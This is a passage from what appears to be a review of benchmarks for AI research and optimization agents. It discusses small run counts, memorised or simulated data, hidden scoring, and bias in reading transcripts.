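Many of the comparisons also rest on very few runs. GPT-6 Astra passed 13 and Opus 5.5 passed 12, a difference too small to rank them. A model with a true pass rate of 70% has a 34% chance of passing all three attempts at a campaign. Kirgis and colleagues studied only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI had written them and had already answered the questions in their own way. The chemistry replay covers one plate and one model, with at most three runs per budget. When its agent could measure all 28 mixtures, it worked through them in order and reached the best one 21st. That may show the agent adapting its search to a generous budget, but it happened in a single run.

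Recorded and simulated data cause other problems. Five of Wen and Liu's six campaigns use measurements from published studies, which a model may have seen in training, and the sixth uses a surrogate model in place of the laboratory. A simulation's assumptions can also change which method does better. When Ding and Feng increased the heat exchange through the greenhouse's side walls on 16 sites, MiMo went from €3.0 behind the Bayesian method to €0.3 ahead. *Agentic Bayesian Optimization through Surrogate-Augmented Autoresearch* (2026) reports that agents identified the standard test function they were searching, although the researchers had shifted it, and then used what they knew about it. A good score on such a function may reflect memory more than skill at choosing trials.

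In most of the tests, the agent knows exactly how its progress will be measured, which is rare in real research. Jaffe and Sherburn removed the scoring method and the validation data from four of their tasks and told the model only that a hidden score existed. Opus 5.0's result fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.06. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant, and the experts always had the score, so they might have lost as much without it. Opus 5.0 often guessed what the hidden data looked like and built its own tests from similar public data. Opus 4.5 mostly tested on a set-aside part of its training data, and those results often predicted the hidden score poorly. Without a known score, an agent has to spend part of its effort working out what to measure before it can compare candidates.

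Much of the evidence about causes comes from people reading transcripts, who can more easily notice the failures they expect. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge this risk, and their own team disagreed about whether the agents lacked creativity, judgement or the ability to abandon an idea. To settle such questions, researchers would have to run one agent many times with the same candidates and budget, changing only its rule for choosing trials. Karim and Keon's extra round of repeats comes close, but changes only the end of the search.
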